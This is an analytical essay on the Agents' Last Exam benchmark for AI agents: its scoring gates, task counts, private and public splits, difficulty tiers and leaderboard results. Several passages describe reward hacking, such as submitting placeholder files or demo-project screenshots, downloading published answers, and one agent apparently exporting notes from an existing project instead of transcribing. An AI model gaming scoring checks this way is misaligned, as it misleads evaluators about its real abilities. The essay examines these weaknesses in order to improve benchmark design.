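ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant, also relies mainly on an LLM judge, which it uses for 90 tasks. It differs from ALE in this respect, although two of its authors, Vincent Koc and Xinyang Han, contributed to both. Koc and colleagues argue that simple text checks are often too brittle for open-ended answers. For example, a program looking for "7 pm" might reject "seven in the evening".

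ALE mostly avoids this problem by telling the agent exactly which files and fields to produce. Code can easily find a number in a named field. But the agent has to follow a strict format that few clients would ask for.

Neither method on its own shows that a high-scoring result would be useful to an employer. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes one way to check. METR's researchers read the code an agent had submitted in one run on each of a set of software tasks, judged whether a project could accept it without substantial extra work, and compared their verdicts with the results of automatic tests. The Berkeley team could do the same with a small sample from each of ALE's domains, for much less than it would cost to have experts mark everything.

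### When a gate gives zero

Work that contains a lot of good material can still get zero if it fails a strict gate. In one task, the agent must write out an orchestral recording and submit a printable score as a PDF, a MIDI file and a screenshot of the notation software. If any of the three is missing, the work gets zero. Otherwise, pitch and rhythm count for 30% each, dynamics (how loudly the musicians play) for 20%, and the choice of instruments and the layout of the score for 10% each.

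A MIDI file with every note correct would therefore get no marks without the other two files. This is easy to defend for the PDF, because an employer who had asked for a printed score could not give an orchestra a MIDI file instead. But no musician needs the screenshot, and an agent that forgot it would still get zero, even if its score and MIDI file were perfect.

Sun and colleagues report that Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 0 on this task. It exported a MIDI file, but they could not confirm that it had produced the PDF or the screenshot. The agent had found a matching project in Dorico, the notation program, and the MIDI file seems to have come from there. If that project contained the same piece, the notes could have been almost perfect without the agent transcribing anything. The gate blocked this shortcut only because files were missing, so an agent that exported all three files from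 the same project might have scored well.

All-or-nothing rules have a similar effect in ShellBench. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the files that supported the choice. They got the same grade as an attempt that recommended a closed restaurant. Every strict gate makes ALE's mean score less able to capture partial progress, as it is meant to.

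Sun and colleagues argue that gates protect against reward hacking, which is earning marks by satisfying the scoring program without doing the job. An agent might submit a placeholder file, an unrelated screenshot or a copy of the original material, and a lenient program might give it some credit for its similarities to the expected result. A gate rejects such a submission before the program measures anything else.

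The timbre-synthesis task, in which the agent must recreate a sound, shows how such a gate can go wrong. A vision model first checks for a picture of a software synthesiser or a digital audio workstation, a program for recording and arranging music. It then looks for signs that someone has worked on the project, such as several tracks, notes entered by hand or knobs moved from their default positions.

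This gate conflicts with Sun's rule that only the finished files matter. An agent could write a short program that produced exactly the right sound and still score 0 because it never opened any audio software. The gate does fit the team's requirement that tasks use the tools experts use, but that requirement is for choosing realistic tasks, and here agents must use those tools to earn marks.

The screenshot is also poor evidence, because an agent could pass both checks by opening a demonstration project that came with the software and taking a picture of it. The gate might therefore admit a dishonest agent, and it might exclude an honest one that used a different method.

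Other ALE tasks include checks for cheating in the submitted work. In the task with the bird and the green screen, a vision model checks that the agent has edited the footage and not just returned the original clip. In the animation task, the agent submits both a video and the editable Blender file that should have produced it. The scoring program renders a second video from the Blender file, and the judge compares the two videos. An agent that submitted a copy of the reference video would be caught unless its Blender file produced the same movement.

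The same approach would suit the timbre task. If the team asked for the synthesiser's settings as an editable file, the scoring program could generate the sound from them and compare it with the reference. A music producer could also use that file to adjust the sound later.

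## What the figure of 1,500 counts and how much was released

The figure of 1,500 tasks is rounded up from 1,490 task instances, which Sun and colleagues divide by status in version 4 of their paper.

| Status | Task instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 150 | 10% |
| Private | 1,017 | 68% |
| Awaiting quality control | 323 | 22% |

1,167 tasks, or 78% of the total, had passed every check. The other 323 may be less ready than the label suggests. In a chart of tasks by field, the paper calls them "expert submissions" and the 1,167 "fully-implemented", so engineers may not have built some of the 323 yet. The abstract gives the more cautious figure of "1K+ tasks", which fits the number that had passed.

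An earlier version of the paper has the same three numbers. The team describes the collection as growing continuously, but either it did not grow between the two versions or nobody updated the count. Snorkel AI gives a target of 5,000 tasks, about 3,500 more than the team has collected so far, but no date for reaching it.

### Instances and workflows

The 1,490 instances come from a smaller number of workflows. The computer-controlled cutting workflow supplies 18 instances. The moulding workflow supplies at least two, because the paper describes a task that uses Moldex3D project 230057 and Snorkel AI lists one that uses project 220089.

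Repeated cases show whether an agent succeeded by luck, but they add little breadth. An agent that cannot operate the cutting software might fail all 18 workpieces for the same reason, and each failure would count separately.

The total number of workflows is uncertain because version 4 gives 960 as both the number of workflows and the number of external submissions. The earlier version does the same, and the public code covers too few tasks to determine which is meant.

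If 960 is the number of workflows, each has about 1.6 instances on average. Setting aside the first instance of each workflow leaves 530. The cutting workflow accounts for 17 of these, so at least 446 of the other workflows have only one instance. ALE would then consist mostly of distinct jobs, with a few that repeat many times. If 960 is only the number of submissions, the number of workflows is unknown.

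The number of workflows in the public code can be estimated from the 6.8% that use a language model as judge and the 11.5% that have scoring code on the agent's machine. The smallest total that fits both percentages is 148, and the next is 191. If the total is 148, nearly every one of the roughly 150 public tasks is a different job, and most of the repeated cases are private or unfinished.

The private tasks are only partly protected, because all the instances of a workflow share one scoring program. Anyone can read the public code for the cutting task and learn how ALE will score the private workpieces, but not their correct shapes.

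### How many tasks are public

Sources also disagree about the size of the first public set.

| Public tasks | Where the number appears | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 153 | The dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data | June 2026 |
| 152 | A Berkeley RDI newsletter | 15 July 2026 |
| 150 | Version 4 of the paper, main count | 27 October 2026 |
| 147 | Snorkel AI's archived page | Stored 25 November 2026 |

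The largest number, 153, comes from ThakiCloud's *Agents Last Exam* (2026), a cloud company's blog post about the dataset. This total is easier to get right than the post's other details, which are less reliable, because it is just the number of records in the dataset. The post estimates that about 130 of the tasks are in computing or business, and it lists no medical tasks.

Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) refers to a "152-task ALE-V1 overall split". Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard page lists 147 tasks, but the results on it seem to cover 152. Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate of 38.2% matches 58 passes out of 152, and GPT-6 Astra's 34.2% matches 52 out of 152. No whole number of passes out of 147 rounds to either percentage.

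The paper's task counts are also inconsistent. Version 4 uses both 150 and 152. In the earlier version, the three difficulty tiers add up to 150 tasks in the text but 149 in the results table.

None of these sources explains the differences. Perhaps the team chose 150 tasks, added a few before publishing the results, and later withdrew some without recalculating old scores. The effect on any one score is small, since 58 passes would be 38.2% of 152 tasks or 39.5% of 147. For the version 1 leaderboard, 152 is the best number to use.

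### Why most tasks are private

Sun and colleagues withhold most of the tasks to limit contamination, which happens when a model is trained on material from the test. A developer may collect the tasks by accident along with millions of other web pages, or may train a model on them deliberately to raise its score. In either case, the score is a less reliable measure of how the model would do on unfamiliar work.

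According to ThakiCloud, each record in the public dataset contains 502 to 5,840 characters of instructions and up to 14 input files, and the licence allows copying and commercial use. The team puts stricter conditions on the correct answers, but a developer can learn a lot from the instructions alone, for instance by paying experts to solve similar problems.

According to Snorkel AI, the team also keeps many tasks private because they need private data or licensed software. The team may never be able to publish these tasks, even if contamination stops being a concern.

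The team plans to replace public tasks with private ones about every six months. In the June talk that Snorkel AI published, Sun accepted that people would train models on the public tasks, but argued that the models' scores would not hold up on the next batch. Their scores are more likely to fall if that batch contains new workflows. An agent trained on one workpiece might keep much of its advantage on another in the same workflow, since the software and scoring are the same.

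If the team replaced all 150 public tasks each time, the 1,017 private ones would last a little over three years, or less if licences prevent the release of many of them. The hardest tasks will run out first, because the whole hardest tier is already public and the private pool has no replacements for it. The team will have to collect new tasks that are just as hard or let the public set become easier.

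Rotation also works with a delay, because a model trained on the current tasks can have an inflated score until the next batch replaces them. Ranking models on private tasks would avoid this problem, and Snorkel AI says the official leaderboard does so. But the pass rates on its version 1 leaderboard are consistent with scoring on 152 public tasks, and it describes version 1.1 as an evaluation of 122 public tasks. The rankings published so far therefore seem to depend on tasks that developers can see.

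Because the team keeps most tasks private, outsiders can inspect only about a tenth of the benchmark. They have to trust that the other tasks have clear instructions, correct answers and fair scoring. The team could reduce this reliance on trust by letting outside specialists review a random sample of private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish the correct answers to public tasks once it retires them.

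### When the answer is already online

Keeping a task private does not hide the public paper or dataset behind it. An agent could still find the published results through a web search and copy them without doing the analysis.

Searching is often a normal part of the job. An accountant who needs a figure from Apple's annual report should look it up. Searching is a problem only if the task is meant to test whether the agent can produce the result itself. In the Fama-French task, for example, the agent has to reconstruct five series that the economist Kenneth French publishes online. If the scoring program compares the agent's numbers with the published ones, the agent could earn full marks by downloading them.

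The team could measure the effect by running the same agent on these tasks with and without web search, or by altering the input data slightly so that the published result was no longer correct. Sun and colleagues report neither test. Turning off search would not remove the problem completely, because a model may also remember a well-known result from its training.

### Whether the public set resembles the whole

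Sun and colleagues tested whether the public tasks are typical of the full collection. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the full pool, which probably means the 1,167 finished tasks, and compared its pass rates in each domain with those on the public tasks alone.

The correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Domains that were hard for the agent in the public set were therefore mostly hard in the full pool too.

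The public tasks are harder overall. The agent passed a larger share of the full pool, and most domains had a higher pass rate there, because the private pool has more easy tasks and none from the hardest tier. Public scores therefore probably understate how agents would do on all 1,500 tasks.

The correlation is also less certain than it looks. If the comparison covered all 13 domains, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.97. Some domains have only one or two public tasks, so passing one task can change their rate a lot. The full pool includes the public tasks, which pushes the two sets of rates closer together. Comparing the public tasks with only the private ones would have been a cleaner test.

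A larger limitation is that the team tested only one agent. The result shows that the public set is a fair guide to which domains are hard for Opus 4.7, but not that several agents would rank in the same order on the private tasks as on the public ones. It also can't reveal contamination. To detect that, the team would have to run several agents on both sets and look for one that did unusually well on the public tasks compared with the others.

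Cost may explain why the team ran only one. Sun and colleagues say that a leading agent's attempt at one task costs $3 to $10 on average, so 1,167 attempts would cost between about $3,500 and $11,700. Cheaper models have since reduced the cost. Snorkel AI estimates that GPT-6 Luna cost $21 to run on all of version 1 and passed 25% of the tasks. At that rate, the 1,167 tasks would cost about $160 in model fees, plus the cost of the virtual machines.

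### What changed in version 1.1

The team replaced the first public set with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a page that tracks published scores, the official leaderboard showed version 1 results on 19 October. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, had reported a score on version 1.1 by 23 October, and the leaderboard showed the new version by 26 October. Version 4 of the paper, published on 27 October, still describes the first set.

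Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks, about 30 fewer than before. Snorkel AI says they still cover all 55 fields, which leaves an average of just over two tasks per field. Unlike the paper's 13 domains, Snorkel AI's 13 industry groups include psychology and neuroscience as a separate group and omit agriculture and environment, so the team must have moved or relabelled some fields.

The new set does not look like the planned rotation, because it came out less than five months after the launch and many of its tasks are old. Of the eight sample tasks Snorkel AI shows for version 1.1, five are also samples on its version 1 page, and a sixth, the design of a circuit board, is in the paper's list of the hardest version 1 tasks.

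Snorkel AI defines the pass rate and mean score the same way for both versions, but it does not list the tasks the team removed, repaired or added. Results for agents on both leaderboards give some indication of the effect of those changes.

| Agent | Pass rate, version 1 | Pass rate, version 1.1 | Mean score, version 1 | Mean score, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 43.4% | 63.2% | 71.6% |
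| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 42.6% | 59.3% | 73.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 30.3% | 53.6% | 48.4% |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 28.3% | 35.2% | 51.6% | 63.0% |

GPT-6 Astra's percentages work out to 52 passes on each version, and Kimi K3's to 43. Their pass rates rose because the total number of tasks fell. GPT-5.6 Sol's passes fell from about 46 to 37.

If the team had only deleted 30 tasks, Sol would have passed about nine of them and the newer Astra none, which seems unlikely. The team may also have changed some tasks or their scoring. Ordinary variation between runs or a different reasoning setting for Sol could explain part of the difference, since Snorkel AI lists Sol's setting only for version 1.1.

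Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. No fixed adjustment would convert one into the other, because some agents gained about eight points and Sol gained nothing. Kimi K3 also moved ahead of Sol. Repairs to Terminal-Bench similarly raised most agents' scores by different amounts.

This makes it harder to measure progress since the launch. The best pass rate was 25.0% on version 1 in June, and GPT-6.2 Astra led version 1.1 with 47.5% by 25 November. Part of that rise comes from the new set of tasks. On version 1 alone, the best result rose to 38.2%, which is still a large improvement in under six months. A direct comparison would require running GPT-6.2 Astra on the old tasks or GPT-5.5 on the new ones, and Snorkel AI's leaderboards include neither result.

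The lead on version 1.1 is also very small. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 58 of the 122 tasks (47.5%) and Qwen 4 passed 57 (46.7%), so another run could easily reverse their order.

Published scores often mix the two versions, and sometimes the two measures. Snorkel AI's version 1.1 page has a chart of the best result for each harness that still shows Codex at 25%, the June figure, although the leaderboard on the same page shows it at 42.6%. LLM Reference ranks a mean score of 75.8% from Google DeepMind in the same column as Moonshot's pass rate of 43.2%. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a mean score of 77.4% and a pass rate of 45.9%. Anyone who mistook the mean score for the pass rate would credit the model with about 38 more tasks than it completed.

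## How the three difficulty tiers were defined

Sun and colleagues divide the public tasks into three tiers, called Near-Term, Full-Spectrum and Last-Exam. They filled Near-Term and Last-Exam according to how well AI agents did on the tasks, and Full-Spectrum so that every field of work had a task in it. The tiers are therefore not three levels of difficulty, although their names may suggest it.

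| Tier | Tasks | How a task qualifies | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | Leading agents can complete part of the work | Frequent testing and short-term competition |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | It represents one of the 55 subdomains | Testing an agent across all fields |
| Last-Exam | 38 | It is among the hardest, and most agents fail it | Occasional tests at major milestones |

### Choosing tasks to fit a budget

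The tiers exist mainly to save money. A leading agent's attempt at one task costs $3 to $10, so running all 152 tasks once costs about $460 to $1,520.

Developers need many such runs. To find out whether a change to a harness helps, they have to test the harness before and after the change, ideally more than once each because results vary. Testing each version three times would take six runs, which would cost up to about $9,100 for the whole set or up to about $4,000 for the Near-Term tasks alone.

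Near-Term can cost more to run than the other tiers because it has the most tasks. In version 4's results, Codex with GPT-5.5 cost $243 on Near-Term, $157 on Full-Spectrum and $170 on Last-Exam. Near-Term is still better value because agents succeed more often there. Codex cost about $10 per task passed in Near-Term and about $13 in Full-Spectrum, and it passed no tasks in Last-Exam. Developers learn very little about a change to their agent if it fails every task both before and after the change.

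Cheaper models have weakened this argument. On the archived version 1 leaderboard, Snorkel AI estimates that GPT-6 Luna cost $7 or less to run on each tier. Claude Opus 5.5 still cost between $380 and $533 per tier, so the tiers remain useful to anyone testing the strongest models.

### Difficulty and coverage

Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks and has to cover 55 subdomains, so it must contain one task from each. An agent's result for a subdomain such as cybersecurity is therefore a single pass or fail in this tier.

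The 55 Full-Spectrum tasks were chosen without regard to difficulty, so some may be as easy as the Near-Term tasks and others as hard as the Last-Exam ones. That mixture would produce average scores between those of the other two tiers. An agent that passes 30% of the Full-Spectrum tasks could be passing nearly all of the easy ones and none of the hard ones, but it could also score 30% if all the tasks were moderately difficult.

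The Full-Spectrum tier is better than the full public set for measuring breadth because it weights every field equally. In the full set, a field with six tasks counts six times as much as a field with one.

The three tier sizes add up to 160, but version 4 gives a total of 152 distinct tasks, so some tasks must be in more than one tier. If no task is in all three, eight are in two. Cursor with the model Composer 2.5 passed 23 Near-Term tasks, 10 Full-Spectrum tasks and no Last-Exam tasks, which adds up to 33. Its overall pass rate corresponds to 31 distinct tasks, so at least two tasks are in both Near-Term and Full-Spectrum.

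In an earlier version of the paper, the tiers added up to 150 tasks, the size of the public set, so the overlap probably arose when the team revised the tiers. Readers can't identify the shared tasks from the public task data because each record has only one tier label.

Adding or averaging the tier results doesn't give an agent's overall score, because the tiers overlap and differ in size. Opus 5.5 passed 36, 18 and 6 tasks in the three tiers, which adds up to 60, but only 58 different tasks. Its overall pass rate is 38.2%, higher than the 34.1% average of its three tier rates, because Near-Term is the largest tier. If the team had released fewer Near-Term tasks and more Last-Exam ones, every agent's overall rate would have been lower.

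### Hard for agents, not necessarily for people

"Hardest" means hardest for the agents the team tested. The team did not sort the tasks by how long experts take or how often people fail, and has published no figures for either.

Specialists would probably have ranked the Last-Exam tasks in a very different order. One task is to extract figures from a company's annual report to US regulators, which is routine work for a junior analyst. Others, judging by their names, include planning the path of a spacecraft with a low-thrust engine, translating a manuscript from Yi (a language of south-western China) and scoring the difficulty of a Portuguese trio's aerobics routine. The annual report task may be hard for an agent mainly because it involves so many figures, all of which must be right for full credit.

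Strict gates, awkward software and the five-hour limit can also keep agents from earning full credit on work that a specialist would find ordinary. Employers therefore should not assume that an agent can replace junior staff because it does well on Near-Term, or that a task needs a senior expert because it is in Last-Exam.

The definitions of the two performance tiers are also open to dispute. The plastic-moulding task seems to be in Last-Exam, although Claude Code with Opus 4.7 earned almost half the available credit on it. Sun and colleagues describe Near-Term tasks as ones that a leading agent can partly complete, and this task evidently fits that description. They may have sorted tasks mainly by full passes and given little weight to partial credit, but they do not say so.

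### No published cut-off

Sun and colleagues do not give a pass rate or score below which a task belongs in Last-Exam. They also do not list the agents whose results they used to sort the tasks.

Agents' Last Exam says that the top pass rates on Near-Term are approaching 40%, which matches the 38.1% that Codex with GPT-5.5 achieved in its results. The team may therefore have sorted the tasks using some of the runs it reported as results. It must also have judged the difficulty of the private tasks, perhaps from its run of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the full pool.

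Without a cut-off, outsiders cannot check whether a task is in the right tier or decide where a new one belongs. The problem will grow as the team replaces public tasks, because "hard for current agents" means something different each year. If the team keeps applying the standard of June 2026, scores on the Last-Exam tier can rise until agents pass nearly all its tasks. If it instead sorts each new batch by how the latest agents perform, scores will stay low however much agents improve, and results from different years will not be comparable.

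A more useful system would give each task two labels. One would show what share of a named group of agents passed the task on a given date, and the other would show whether the task belonged to the set that covers every subdomain. Users could then choose tasks by difficulty, field or both.

### Selecting the tasks that agents fail

The team put tasks in the Last-Exam tier because agents failed them, so a low average pass rate at launch was almost guaranteed. The abstract of version 4 nonetheless presents that low rate as evidence that agents are far from mastering the benchmark.

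To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that five agents attempt 100 equally hard tasks, and each agent has a 20% chance of passing each task. The chance that all five fail a particular task is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about 33 tasks will have no passes. If the researchers label these 33 the hardest tier, the agents' pass rate on it is 0%. But these tasks are no harder than the others, and if the same agents tried again, each would pass about 20% of them.

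ALE's tasks do differ in difficulty, so the real effect must be smaller than this. Some of the 38 tasks may still be in the tier partly because of bad luck in the early runs. Faulty tasks are also more likely to end up there.

This problem affects the overall pass rate less, and that rate was still low. The best agent in version 4's results passed 24.0% of the 152 tasks, although the public set is harder than the private pool.

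Including tasks that nearly every agent fails keeps a benchmark useful for longer, because it can measure progress only while agents have room to improve. Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, for example, so it can no longer separate them well. A later rise in scores on tasks that nearly every agent once failed is real evidence of improvement. Researchers can use Last-Exam this way as long as they treat the launch score as a starting point, not as a measure of how much professional work agents can do.

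### From 2.6% to below 1%

At the launch in early June, the average full pass rate on Last-Exam was 2.6%. By 30 June, Snorkel AI was giving the average as below 1%. Version 4 of the paper, which appeared in October, uses the same wording.

The 2.6% figure is easy to misread because it also appears in version 4 with a different meaning. There are 38 Last-Exam tasks, so an agent that passes one in a single run has a pass rate of 2.6%, and an agent that passes two has 5.3%. In version 4, four of the 16 main combinations of harness and model have a rate of 2.6% and the rest have zero. The average across all 16 is about 0.7%.

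Part of the fall came from adding new agents. The paper's bibliography shows that the team looked up Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 on 11 June, eight days after the first version. None of the three passed a Last-Exam task in version 4's results. But an earlier version compared 14 combinations, which averaged 2.6%, and adding three zeros would lower that average only to 2.1%. Some agents already in the table must also have lost passes, or the team must have removed some of those agents.

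The most likely explanation is that the team moved tasks between tiers. The sum of the tier sizes rose from 150 to 160, so at least one tier's set of tasks changed. The best overall pass rate with GPT-5.5 fell only slightly between the two versions, from 25.3% to 24.0%, which suggests that agents were still passing most of the same tasks. If the team removed a few tasks from Last-Exam that agents had passed, its average would fall even though no agent had got worse.

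Some apparently leftover wording in the introduction to version 4 supports this explanation. It still puts Codex with GPT-5.5 at "under 10% on the hardest" tier, although the pass rate there is zero. That wording would make more sense if Codex had passed two or three tasks in an earlier version of the tier. But stricter scoring or new runs could also have removed those passes, and Sun and colleagues do not explain the change.

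This tier is so small that moving a few tasks can change the average by more than a new model does. The fall from 2.6% to below 1%, whatever its cause, therefore does not mean that agents became less capable in June.

### How newer agents did in each tier

Agents that the team probably did not use to sort the tasks provide the best test of the tiers. The table compares three results from version 4 of the paper with six later results from the version 1 leaderboard, as Snorkel AI had archived it by 25 November.

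| Agent | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 4 of the paper** | | | | |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| **Archived leaderboard** | | | | |
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 53.7% | 32.7% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 52.2% | 30.9% | 10.5% | 34.2% |
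| Codex, GPT-6 Sol | 50.7% | 29.1% | 13.2% | 32.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 30.0% | 5.3% | 30.6% |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 38.8% | 29.1% | 10.5% | 28.3% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Luna | 38.8% | 23.6% | 10.5% | 25.0% |

The archived leaderboard supports the order of the tiers. All 45 agents did best on Near-Term, and none did better on Last-Exam than on Full-Spectrum. If the team had sorted equally hard tasks by luck, as in the simplified example, a new agent would pass about the same share of tasks in each tier. Opus 5.5 passed more than half of the Near-Term tasks and fewer than one in six of the Last-Exam tasks, a gap far too large to be chance. The early agents' failures therefore help predict which tasks later agents will find hard, even though the team's method exaggerated the difference between tiers at first.

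Some of the tier descriptions are already out of date. The top pass rate on Near-Term has risen from just under 40% to well over 50%. By 25 November, 24 of the 45 agents had passed at least one Last-Exam task, so most agents no longer score zero on that tier. Most of its tasks are still very hard, and Opus 5.5 failed 32 of the 38.

Near-Term was also further from being solved than its name suggests. Opus 5.5 failed 31 of its 67 tasks, almost as many as it failed in Last-Exam. It failed 94 distinct public tasks in all, so about two-thirds of the remaining room for improvement was outside Last-Exam, the tier the team intended to provide it. Last-Exam will become more important once agents can pass most of the other two tiers.

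Results in the Last-Exam tier are too coarse to rank agents. Opus 5.5 passed six of the 38 tasks, GPT-6 Sol five and GPT-6 Astra four. If the tasks were a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's pass rate would run from about 7% to 30%, which includes the pass rates of the other two. GPT-6 Luna also passed four tasks, at an estimated cost of $7 compared with $350 for GPT-6 Astra, but it was far behind on the other two tiers.

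The mean score is more informative here because it includes partial credit. In version 4's results, Codex's mean score on Last-Exam tasks rose from 0.0% with GPT-5.4 to 11.2% with GPT-5.5, although it passed none of them with either model. The best mean score on the tier was 12.8% in version 4 and later rose to 33.9% with Opus 5.5. Agents were getting much further with these tasks but still finished few of them.

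The same model's results can also vary a lot between runs. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 passed 18 Near-Term tasks in version 4 and 29 on the archived leaderboard. Its total cost roughly doubled, from about $1,900 to $3,985, so it may have run at a higher reasoning setting. Claude Code with Fable 5 went from no passes to three on Last-Exam, and its cost also roughly doubled. Snorkel AI warns that the variant of Fable 5 that Anthropic served during the tests may not have been the full model. An agent can therefore fail a task in one run and pass it in another, which is one more reason for the team to publish the runs it used to sort tasks into tiers.

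These are the latest results broken down by tier. For version 1.1, the revised set of 122 tasks, Snorkel AI gives only each agent's overall pass rate and mean score, so the 45.9% of tasks that Gemini 4 Carbon passed could include many of the hardest ones or almost none.
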